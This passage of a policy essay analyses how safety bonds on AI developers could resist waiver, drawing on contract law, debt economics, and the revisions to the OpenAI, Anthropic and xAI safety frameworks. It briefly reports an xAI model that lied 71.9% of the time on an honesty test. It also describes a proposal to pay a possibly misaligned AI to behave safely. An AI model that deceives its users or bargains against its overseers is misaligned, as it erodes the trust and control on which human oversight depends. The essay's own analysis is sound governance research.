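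The fund would have difficulty showing reliance, because nobody can reasonably plan around money that arrives only if a developer breaches its commitments. The fund also cannot sue until the breach, and by then the agency and the developer may already have settled. Assent is much easier to show, because the agency could send the fund a letter on the day it signs the bond, and the fund could sign and return it.

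A term that forbids changes works here too because a third person holds a right under it, although Cardozo held that two parties can always cancel such a term between themselves. Under Section 311, if the agency sells a waiver anyway and the waiver doesn't bind the fund, the fund can also claim whatever the agency received for it. An agency that took $250 million would have to give it to the fund, and the developer would still owe the fund the other $250 million.

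English law reaches a similar result through the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*. The parties need a third party's consent to a change that would affect its right if it has told the promisor, here the developer, that it assents to the promise. They also need consent if the third party has relied on the promise and the developer knows this or should have foreseen it. The contract has to identify the third party by name, class or description, but a bond could name a fund that doesn't exist yet. A court can dispense with the fund's consent only in narrow cases, for example if nobody can find the fund.

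The developer and the agency can avoid all this when they draft the bond, because the Act lets them reserve the power to change it without the outsider's consent. According to the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 Explanatory Notes*, the consent rule also covers only changes that the parties agree on, and doesn't affect a contract that lets one party alter the terms alone. If the bond allowed the agency alone to revise the list of tests, the agency could drop two of them in May without asking the fund.

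In both countries, the fund can itself sue the developer, so the agency can't waive the penalty just by doing nothing. Doing nothing was the easiest way to avoid the signature clause in *Rock Advertising*.

### Adding the fund to the bargain

With only the developer and the agency at the table, the joint gain from waiver was (1 − a)F + D + E. If the fund has to agree, its loss of (1 − a)F counts as well, so the joint gain for the three of them is

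S = D + E

If forfeiture causes no further damage and costs nothing to enforce, S is zero. No settlement can then leave all three parties better off, so the penalty returns to $500 million and the developer finishes its tests.

| What happens to the forfeited money | Who must agree to a waiver | Joint gain | Effective penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| It goes to a fund without a right | Developer and agency | 500 | 250 |
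| It goes to a fund with a right | Developer, agency and fund | 0 | 500 |
| Someone destroys it | Developer and agency | 500 | 250 |

*In millions of dollars, with D and E at zero and an even split of any gain.*

Destroying a forfeited bond does no more to prevent a waiver than paying it to a fund that has no enforceable right to it. If the money would otherwise be destroyed, nobody loses when the developer gets it back, so nobody has a claim that would stop the waiver. Holden and Malani's cash-burning machine avoids this problem only because no one can switch it off.

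Forfeiture may also cause other losses. Suppose it would cost the developer $100 million in lost business and the agency $50 million in legal expenses. The developer, the agency and the fund would then gain a total of $150 million by settling. If they split this equally, the developer pays the fund $550 million, and the agency receives no payment but avoids its legal expenses. The bond still deters early release, which is worth only $300 million to the developer.

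The fund is a much weaker safeguard in May, when it has the same reason as the agency to sell permission to skip the tests. Suppose neither of them cares about the tests. If the developer, the agency and the fund split the $300 million evenly, each gets $100 million, so the developer pays $200 million for permission to release early. It would have paid $150 million if only the agency had to agree. The fund's veto raises the price by a third, but the developer still skips the tests.

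### How an outsider gives way

Hart and Moore worried in 1988 that the outsider might collude with one of the parties, and the same concern applies to the fund. Its trustees decide whether to consent, but the $500 million isn't theirs. A trustee who hopes for a job at the developer, or for a large donation to another cause, may accept far less than the fund is owed. The risk therefore depends largely on who appoints the trustees and whether anybody can sue them for giving the money away.

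The fund may also lack the money to enforce its right. Suppose the developer keeps the money until a court orders it to pay, and a lawsuit would cost each side $30 million. With an 80% chance of winning, the fund can expect $370 million after its costs, while the developer can expect to lose $430 million. They would probably settle for about $400 million, still enough to deter the breach. But if the fund doesn't have $30 million and can't borrow it, its threat to sue isn't credible and the developer doesn't have to offer anything. A deposit that a bank pays out by default largely solves this, because the developer then has to sue instead.

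Bonds are meant to protect the public, but members of the public can't all sign a letter of assent. American courts usually assume that members of the public can't sue over a contract their government has made, even if they benefit from it. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let a county that ran clinics sue drug companies for overcharging. The companies had promised the federal government low prices, but the Court held that these agreements merely repeated duties set by statute, and that Congress hadn't let the clinics enforce those duties. A law requiring AI developers to post bonds would need to state that the fund can sue.

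Without such a right, the public is like the Boeing families, who could comment on a settlement but not refuse it. Someone else has to act for the public, and OpenAI's recent history gives some idea of what might happen then.

### OpenAI's promises to humanity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The attorney general could object to a change on behalf of people who had no vote on it, although there was no bond or forfeiture.

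OpenAI originally planned to end its nonprofit's control over its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed it to reconsider, and it agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation. In October 2025, both attorneys general said they would not object to the restructuring.

Delaware obtained several commitments in return. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee's chair may attend the corporation's board meetings but can't be one of its directors.

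The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a separate contract with similar terms. It binds only OpenAI and the attorney general, who can end it at any time if both agree in writing. It sets no sum that OpenAI would lose for a breach. As with an ordinary two-party contract, the people it is meant to benefit have no right to refuse a change.

Some of the promises last only while the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, and the nonprofit's board decides whether to give up those shares. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of mission or control. The notice requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto, but the attorney general keeps all existing legal powers and could go to court in those 21 days.

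California also wants other things from OpenAI. The memorandum mentions thousands of jobs, over a billion dollars a year in economic benefits, and additional future tax revenue, and OpenAI promises to keep its headquarters in the state. None of this shows that Bonta traded safety for jobs, and the commitments are stronger than OpenAI's first plan. But if OpenAI asked a later attorney general to relax a safety term, that official would have these benefits to consider, like the government obligee that depends on a developer's taxes.

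Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group that had urged the attorneys general to intervene, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit did try once, in November 2023, when its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his candour. Murray and Andhov recount in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026) that pressure from Microsoft and the employees brought him back within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left. The board had ample legal power, but it couldn't run the company if the staff walked out.

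### A donor takes OpenAI to court

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in federal court in August 2024 to hold it to its charitable purpose. Twelve former employees filed a brief supporting him, but California's attorney general declined to join.

Musk had to show that he was entitled to sue. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the restructuring at that stage. She indicated that she would be inclined to block it if the donations had created a charitable trust, but that Musk had no standing if they hadn't (Fortune, 2025).

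In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers allowed Musk's case against OpenAI to go to trial. Her ruling (FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*) traces how California came to let more people enforce a charity's promises. Before 1964 only the attorney general could do so. The state's Supreme Court then allowed others with a "sufficient special interest", such as trustees, to sue, partly because an attorney general can't easily police every charity. In 2005 a court let a donor sue over an endowed chair in heart surgery, because UCLA had taken the money but hadn't hired anyone qualified. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could sue as a donor too, even though he had given the money through intermediaries (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*).

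After a three-week trial, an advisory jury took two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The jury never considered whether OpenAI had broken a promise. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that it never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he couldn't control the company. Musk had asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity. He put them at up to $134 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), and announced an appeal the day after the verdict. SFist (2026) noted that an antitrust claim in the same case was still unresolved then.

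Murray and Andhov, who teach law, conclude that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. The verdict took 21 months and was about the deadline for suing. Some of these difficulties wouldn't affect a safety bond. A fund named in the bond would not need to prove standing, and a release date leaves little doubt about when the breach occurred, but the fund would still have to sue in time.

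Musk also owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI. That made him keen to sue and able to afford it, but it also gave OpenAI an easy way to discredit his motives. A rival developer that held a safety bond would also be keen to sue and able to afford it, and the developer that posted the bond could discredit its motives in the same way.

### Acting for someone who can't sign

AI systems can't sign contracts either, but some researchers want to promise a possibly misaligned AI future compensation if it behaves safely and does useful work in the meantime. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a way to do this, which came from a discussion with Gabriel Weil, who co-wrote the catastrophe-bond proposal.

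The laboratory makes a separate contract with each of several people whom the AI trusts. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the laboratory, and this duty helps make the contract binding. The laboratory agrees to pay each of them if the AI keeps its side of the bargain and would spend the money acceptably. If the laboratory doesn't pay, they can sue. They also promise the AI that they will spend the money as it asks, but no court would enforce that promise. Nardo suggests choosing people from several countries in case one legal system fails.

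The public could use the first half of this arrangement. Instead of one $500 million bond, the developer could sign ten $50 million bonds with ten independent charities, each entitled to its bond's money after a breach. The charities would not have to rely on third-party beneficiary law, since each would be a party to its own contract. If three of them waived their claims, the developer would still lose $350 million, more than the early release is worth.

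The second half is less promising. A lawyer who commented on the post asked what would stop the laboratory from bankrupting these people or settling with them quietly, and suggested insurance or escrow. Another reader also proposed escrow, so that nobody could be tempted to keep the money. In the same discussion, Nardo has moved towards thinking that most of the credibility comes from particular people's habit of keeping promises rather than from legal mechanisms.

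An AI can at least name the people it trusts, but the public can't easily choose ten charities, and the developer would probably choose lenient ones. The scheme is a usable way to divide the right to enforce, provided someone other than the developer picks the holders and a bank holds the money.

### Why many holders are harder to bargain with

*Debt and Seniority* (Hart and Moore, 1995) studies a similar division in company debt. It considers a manager who likes running a big company and will invest in anything he can finance. Existing debt can stop him from financing a project that loses money while still letting him finance a profitable one. Suppose the company's existing business is worth 100 and it owes 100 to old lenders, whom it has to repay before anyone else. The manager wants to borrow 60 for a project that will bring in only 40. New lenders refuse, because the company would then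 be worth 140 and only 40 would remain for them after the old lenders took their 100. If the project would bring in 80, the new lenders could recover their 60, and it goes ahead.

But the old debt can also block good projects. If the existing business turns out to be worth only 70, a project that brings in 80 leaves just 50 for new lenders after the old debt is paid, and they won't lend. A single bank that held all the old debt would reduce it to 85, because it would then collect 85 instead of 70. Thousands of separate bondholders probably wouldn't, because each would rather keep its full claim and let the others reduce theirs. Hart and Moore assume that the old lenders are too scattered to renegotiate, so the debt that restrains the manager sometimes also makes the company lose a good project.

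Bolton and Scharfstein (1996), in *Optimal Debt Structure and the Number of Creditors*, allow debt to be renegotiated but find that a second creditor makes renegotiation more expensive for the company. For example, suppose a company has enough cash to repay its debt but keeps the cash instead. Its machines are worth 12 to the company and nothing to a lender who seizes them. With one lender, the two sides split the 12 equally, so the company pays 6 to keep the machines. With two lenders, each can seize half the machines, and neither half is of any use without the other, so any of the three parties can block a deal. If the three share the 12 equally, the company pays 8, which makes defaulting on purpose less attractive.

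The second lender causes trouble if the company really has no money. An outside buyer might then want the machines, but it would also have to strike a deal with both lenders. It would keep only 4 of the 12, instead of the 6 it would keep with a single lender. If finding out whether the machines suit it costs 5, the buyer won't look into them. Bolton and Scharfstein conclude that sound companies should borrow from several lenders and risky ones from a single lender.

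The jump from 6 to 8 is the same one that the fund's veto caused in May, when the price of permission rose from $150 million to $200 million. If n parties besides the developer have to agree and everyone takes an equal share, the developer pays

300 × n/(n + 1)

With ten funds and the agency, n is 11 and the price is $275 million. In this model, the price gets closer to $300 million as more parties join but never reaches it, so the developer would always gain a little by skipping its tests.

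Real negotiations with eleven parties may well collapse, though. Suppose all ten funds must consent, and each has a 10% chance of refusing whatever the offer, perhaps because its trustees care about the tests. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With fifty funds, it is over 99%. Funds that share advisers or donors would tend to decide alike, which would lower these chances. Including one fund that certainly wants the tests finished is more reliable than relying on the number of funds.

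### A right that a majority can't remove

If the funds decided by majority vote, the developer would have to win over just over half of them. For most bonds that companies sell to the public, US law doesn't let a majority of holders cancel the payments owed to the rest. Under section 316(b) of the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, a holder's right to principal and interest "shall not be impaired or affected without the consent of such holder" (Dechert's *Second Circuit Issues Reversal in Closely Watched Marblegate Case* (2017)).

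Education Management Corporation, which ran for-profit colleges, found a way around this. In 2014 it was in financial trouble, with $1.3 billion of secured debt and $217 million of unsecured debt. It drew up two plans. The first needed the consent of every creditor (Quimbee's *Marblegate Asset Management, LLC v. Education Management Finance Corporation*). In the second, the secured creditors would seize the company's assets and sell them to a new subsidiary, which would compensate only the creditors who had agreed. A creditor that refused would keep its bonds on the same terms, but the company that owed it money would have no assets left.

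Marblegate, an investment firm that held some of the unsecured notes, refused. A district court ordered the company to keep paying it in full, but a federal appeals court reversed that order 2–1 in January 2017. Justia's *Marblegate Asset Management v. Education Management Finance Corp* (2017) summarises the ruling as holding that section 316(b) prohibits only changes to a bond's core payment terms without the holder's consent, and doesn't guarantee that the company will have the money to pay. The law firm Chapman and Cutler warned that this might embolden other companies, though creditors could still use state laws against moving assets out of their reach. Marblegate sued again that year on a different legal theory (Seward & Kissel's *Marblegate Sues under New Legal Theory after Second Circuit Loss* (2017)).

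A fund with an unalterable right against an empty subsidiary of an AI developer would be no better off than Marblegate. A cash deposit would have avoided a similar problem for James Hardie's foundation. The bond should therefore protect the deposit as well as the right to it, for example by requiring every fund's consent before the bank releases any money to the developer.

### Mortgages with one owner and with many

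The American housing crisis was a large test of whether dispersed claims make enforcement stricter. Banks had kept some mortgages and securitised others, meaning they sold them to trusts owned by many investors. In both cases, a company called a servicer collected the payments. When a borrower stopped paying, the servicer could foreclose, which means taking and selling the home, or offer easier terms. Foreclosing is similar to enforcing a bond, and offering easier terms is similar to waiving it.

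Piskorski, Seru and Vig (2010), in *Securitization and Distressed Loan Renegotiation*, compared similar loans that were seriously overdue. The foreclosure rate was 3 to 7 percentage points lower (13–32% in relative terms) for loans that banks had kept than for loans sold to investors, and the gap was larger for borrowers with better credit. Banks may have kept better loans, which would bias the comparison. Piskorski and colleagues therefore also compared loans that went bad so early that the original lender had to buy them back with loans that went bad slightly later and stayed with investors. They again found fewer foreclosures on the bank-held loans.

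Adelino, Gerardi and Willen (2013) doubt that securitisation was the main obstacle to renegotiation. In *Why Don't Lenders Renegotiate More Home Mortgages?*, they found that servicers seldom renegotiated loans, whether securitised or held by banks. In a 2009 version of the paper, servicers had reduced the monthly payments on only about 3% of seriously delinquent loans, with little difference between the two kinds. They argue that lenders don't know which borrowers will catch up without help and which will default again despite it. About 30% of the borrowers caught up without help, so giving them easier terms would have been a pure loss to the lender, and many who did get help defaulted again.

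The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one counts foreclosures and the other counts changes to loan terms. A servicer can avoid a foreclosure without changing the terms by waiting. A third study, by Agarwal and colleagues (2011), found that bank-held loans were 26–36% more likely to be renegotiated, an effect in the same direction as the one Piskorski and colleagues found. Even so, the effect of dispersed ownership looks moderate, and most troubled borrowers got no concession.

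One reason for a moderate effect is that the servicer decided for all the investors, within the limits of its contract. If many funds owned the rights to a safety bond but left the decisions to one manager, the developer would again have only one person to persuade.

Dispersing the claim might not deter an early release even if it made talks fail much more often. When the fund had no right to refuse and talks failed 10% of the time, the expected penalty was $275 million. If dispersion raised the failure rate by half, to 15%, the penalty would rise to $287.5 million, still below the $300 million that the early release is worth. This calculation is only illustrative, because mortgage borrowers and AI developers differ in almost every way. But it suggests that giving one reliable fund a firm right to refuse would deter early release more effectively than dispersing the claim among many holders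 whose manager can waive it on their behalf.

### Creditors who gain from a default

Somebody else could also pay an obligee when it enforces the bond. Lenders can buy credit default swaps, a kind of insurance that pays out if a borrower defaults but often doesn't if the lender voluntarily agrees to easier terms. *Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem* (Bolton and Oehmke, 2011) analyzes how this changes the bargain between lender and borrower. An "empty creditor" is a lender with so much of this insurance that it no longer minds if the borrower goes bankrupt.

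Suppose a lender would recover 40 from a bankrupt company, while the company could pay up to 80 if it survived. If they split the gain evenly, they settle for 60. If the lender also has insurance that pays 30 on bankruptcy, it would get 70 in bankruptcy, and the settlement rises to 75. If the insurance pays 50, the lender would get 90 in bankruptcy, more than the company can offer, so the company goes bankrupt even though this destroys 40 of value.

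Bolton and Oehmke find that some insurance for lenders against default can help borrowers too. A company that can't easily escape its debts has less reason to default on purpose, so lenders will lend it more. But lenders tend to buy more insurance than is good for both sides, because they don't bear the full cost of the extra bankruptcies.

The same device could make an agency prefer enforcement while the whole $500 million still goes to the research fund. Suppose an insurer pays the agency G if forfeiture goes ahead and nothing if the agency waives it. Enforcement costs the agency $20 million, and the fund has no right to refuse a waiver. If the law forbids the agency to take payment for a waiver, $25 million is enough for G, because the agency gains $5 million by enforcing. If the agency may sell waivers, the effective penalty is $240 million plus half of G, so G has to be $120 million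 to deter a breach worth $300 million.

At that level, the insurer would be keen for the agency to waive the penalty and could offer it almost $120 million to do so, which would cancel the effect of the insurance. The insurer therefore has to stay out of the talks, and a ban on payments to the agency must cover the insurer as well as the developer.

An obligee with insurance may also try to bring about a breach. In 2013 a unit of Blackstone that held default swaps on Codere, a Spanish gaming company, offered Codere a loan on condition that it pay the interest on its bonds a couple of days late. The late payment counted as a default, and the swaps paid out. An insured safety agency wouldn't need to offer the developer anything. If the developer asked for a few more days with an official testing laboratory to finish the last test, the agency could refuse and wait for the release date.

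## When a waiver is justified and how to allow it

An insured agency that refuses to give a developer a few more days for its last test enforces the bond as written but makes nobody safer. A bond that nobody could waive would sometimes be enforced with no gain in safety too, even if everyone involved meant well.

A required test can waste effort or do harm. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once called for a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company switched to six months in 2024 because the shorter interval had led its staff to test frequently rather than thoroughly. This explanation is plausible, though outsiders can't be sure of the motive because the change also saved work. A bond tied to the old schedule would have given Anthropic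 a financial incentive to keep running less thorough tests.

A trigger can go off by mistake. Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI that automates AI research in both April and July 2026 because it kept finding cases that the wording handled badly. But a developer can also call a trigger mistaken because it is inconvenient. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. The Midas Project recounts that, a week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, explaining that the limit didn't apply to coding models.

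An emergency might call for early release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If attackers were breaking into hospitals in June, defenders would want such a model immediately. Attackers would want it too, so the bond in the example requires a test of this ability. A waiver limited to a few trusted defenders would be much easier to justify than one for a public launch.

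The hardest case is a rival that goes ahead without safeguards, and developers have already used it to explain why they loosened their promises.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if a model became too capable for the safeguards it had in place. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026, in what Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic (2026) gave these reasons:

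- **Tests rarely settle the matter.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before they ended.
- **Governments had done little.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would persuade them to act.
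- **One company might be unable to comply.** A RAND report calls the highest level of security for a model "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Most of these reasons are weaker when applied to the $500 million bond, though the argument about rivals applies in full. Whether the developer finished a named test is clear, even if the result is ambiguous. Anthropic had also made promises about models several generations away, whereas the bond covers a few months of testing that the developer has already planned.

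According to The Midas Project, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, also objected that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. A $500 million bond that is forfeited if a system is found to be dangerous would create the same pressure. A bond that depends on finishing the tests, whatever the results, largely avoids this.

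The Midas Project replies that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. It accepts the argument about rivals but concludes that every developer needs the same rule. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who followed the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. If they are right, a justified change for one developer can still make the next developer's promise less believable.

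Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. It will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its close competitors can make that case and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the temptation to hurry is greatest. Anthropic also warns that it often won't have the information to tell which situation it is in, so an agency could hardly prove a breach.

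In November 2026, without having made a binding promise to do so, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Its chief executive calls six weeks very substantial when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The delay is evidence that a developer can show restraint without binding itself. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could have cancelled it without penalty.

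### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes an exception to the promise, set out in advance. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

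An exception written in advance has one advantage over a waiver, which is that outsiders can read it before they rely on the promise. But OpenAI judges every condition itself. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it sounds, because five developers could each loosen their safeguards a little and each correctly find that its own change added little to the risk the others had already created. Loosening safeguards could also save a lot of money, since OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

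In the bond example, early release is worth $300 million because a rival is launching in June. A clause that excused the developer whenever a rival launched would cancel the bond in the situation it was written for. A narrower clause could drop a test only if the rival had released a model with the same dangerous ability and no safeguards. If anyone can already use the rival's model to make a biological weapon, testing the developer's model for that ability achieves less, though a second dangerous model still adds some risk. The bond would still require the test for breaking into networks.

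### What flexibility costs

Suppose that finishing the tests on time turns out to be the wrong thing to do with probability u, and that society then loses L if nobody can waive the bond. Suppose also that the possibility of a waiver raises the chance of an opportunistic breach by x, and that such a breach does net harm H. Allowing waivers is worthwhile if

uL > (1 − u)xH

L is the loss that occurs when the developer holds back a model that people urgently need. It doesn't include the $500 million, because if the developer releases the model anyway and pays, the research fund gains what the developer loses.

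As an invented example, let u be 5% and L be $800 million, so the ability to waive is worth $40 million. Let H be $300 million, and let the value of early release be equally likely to fall anywhere from zero to $600 million. If nobody can waive the bond, the developer breaches when early release is worth more than $500 million, which has a one in six chance of happening.

Suppose the agency waives every unwarranted forfeiture but also wrongly excuses one opportunistic breach in ten. The expected penalty for such a breach falls to $450 million, and the chance of one rises to one in four. The extra breaches cost $24 million on average, less than the $40 million, so allowing waivers is worthwhile. If the agency wrongly excuses three in ten, the cost is $71 million and the bond would be better with no waivers. The break-even rate of wrongful excuses is about one in six, or one in twenty if an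 opportunistic breach does $1 billion of harm.

The case for waivers therefore depends heavily on how well the decision-maker can tell a good excuse from a bad one. The agency that can't take payment and saves $20 million by not enforcing the bond would excuse everyone.

### Debt that is too hard to restructure

Government debt shows how contracts can become too hard to renegotiate. Courts can't seize a country's assets as they could a company's, so lenders look for other ways to make it pay, such as making their contracts hard to renegotiate, for example by requiring every bondholder's consent. In *Structuring and Restructuring Sovereign Debt*, Bolton and Jeanne (2007) show that such contracts make repayment more likely, but that competition between lenders can make a country's debt harder to restructure than it should be.

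For example, suppose a country owes two lenders 50 each. Defaulting would cost it 120 in a good year and 60 in a bad one, and one year in ten is bad. The first lender's contract is hard to change and the second's is easy. The country pays the first lender in full, which leaves up to 70 in a good year and 10 in a bad one that it would still pay to avoid default. It bargains with the second lender over that amount. If they split it evenly, the second lender gets 35 in a good year and 5 in a bad one, or 32 on average, and the country never defaults.

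The second lender can do better by making its contract hard to change as well. It then gets 50 in good years and nothing in bad years, when the country would rather suffer a default costing 60 than pay 100. Its average rises by 13 to 45. But the others lose a total of 19, because the first lender's average falls from 50 to 45 and the country's average cost rises from 82 to 96.

Some rigidity was useful here because the first lender always got its money, but there was too much of it because each lender could choose its own terms. Bolton and Jeanne suggest that a well-designed bankruptcy procedure for countries could help. Argentina had no such procedure in 2014. About 93% of its bondholders had accepted easier terms, but it defaulted because a US court barred it from paying them unless it also paid the rest in full.

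Ten charities that each held a $50 million safety bond could behave like these lenders. Each would want a claim that nobody could reduce, and none would be harmed if a hospital had to wait for a model it urgently needed. Somebody other than the claimants should therefore decide how hard the bond is to change.

### Six rules for changing a bond

| Rule | What it alters in the bargain | Who could still abuse it |
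|---|---|---|
| Changes apply only to later models | Blocks the rewrite in May for the current model | A developer that buys permission a year ahead |
| Changes take effect after three months | Removes most of the $300 million gain in May, but little of the gain after a breach | A developer that files requests just in case |
| The agency publishes its reasons | Lowers E, if a waiver attracts criticism | An agency that gives vague reasons |
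| An independent fund must consent | Cuts the joint gain after a breach to D + E | A fund that holds out for money |
| A new term must be at least as strict | Leaves a gain in May only if the new test is quicker or cheaper | Whoever judges strictness |
| The money sits in a separate fund during a dispute | Lowers E, because the agency need not sue to collect | An obligee that invents a breach |

Limiting changes to later models helps an agency that might give way to a developer in a hurry, but it does less about an agency that doesn't care about the tests. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that speed will be worth $300 million for the next model, and otherwise it will be worth nothing. Permission to skip the tests, bought a year ahead, is then worth $75 million to the developer, and the agency could sell it for half of that.

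The length of a waiting period matters a great deal. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Nolan reports that Anthropic will try only 14 days. For a bond, a 14-day wait would let a developer request a waiver on 1 May and still release in June. Even a 90-day wait fails if the developer files a request every winter and withdraws it if the waiver proves unnecessary, so requests should lapse unless they are based on a new fact.

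Companies' public explanations for changing their commitments have so far often been incomplete. Zhu found that Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its commitments in version 3.0, but omitted the substance or direction of 58 of the 86 material changes. Across all the companies, such omissions affected 60% of changes before California began to require a justification and 67% afterward, though there are too few revisions to explain the increase. For its next revision, Anthropic published a marked-up copy that showed all five material changes, including two that its written summaries had omitted. A bond should therefore require a marked-up copy and a list of every change, as well as reasons. Even with these disclosures, public criticism deters a waiver only if the waiver is unpopular.

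An independent fund is a good safeguard against the sale of a waiver, but it is poorly placed to judge whether a waiver is justified, because it would lose $500 million by agreeing to one even if the bond had been triggered by mistake. A body with no claim to the money may be too lenient, since it loses nothing by granting a waiver. The bond could let a panel with no claim decide only whether one of a few listed grounds existed, such as a recording error or an emergency that the government had declared before the release. Any other waiver would need the fund's consent.

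Anthropic's policy already requires approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if the company relies heavily on the risks that other developers create to justify going ahead. But the board can amend the policy after only consulting the trust, so it could remove the trust's veto without the trust's agreement. A bond should require the same consent to change its consent rule as to grant a waiver.

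The requirement of equal strictness lets a developer replace a slow test with a faster one that works as well. Anthropic similarly promises that any changes to the details of its current protections against chemical and biological weapons will leave them at least as robust. However, a replacement may only look as strict as the original. Zhu found that OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but that the next version kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation. The rule also doesn't help when a test is useless but nobody knows how to replace it.

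Immediately moving the money into a separate fund removes the developer's reason to drag out a dispute. It also lets an obligee pressure an innocent developer, which would lose $25 million a year in interest at 5%. Paying the interest to whoever wins and setting a deadline for the decision would reduce that pressure.

This last rule can also handle an emergency that leaves no time for consent. The developer releases the model, the $500 million goes into the separate fund, and the panel decides afterward whether the excuse was good. A developer with a 90% chance of convincing the panel expects to lose $50 million. A developer with a flimsy excuse and a 10% chance expects to lose $450 million, so it finishes its tests even if early release is worth $300 million to it. The rule can still fail when the developer with the 90% chance would earn less than $50 million from an emergency release that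 is worth far more to the public. A government that wanted the model released could offer to cover the loss if the panel ruled against the developer, but the government would have to make that offer publicly and before the release.
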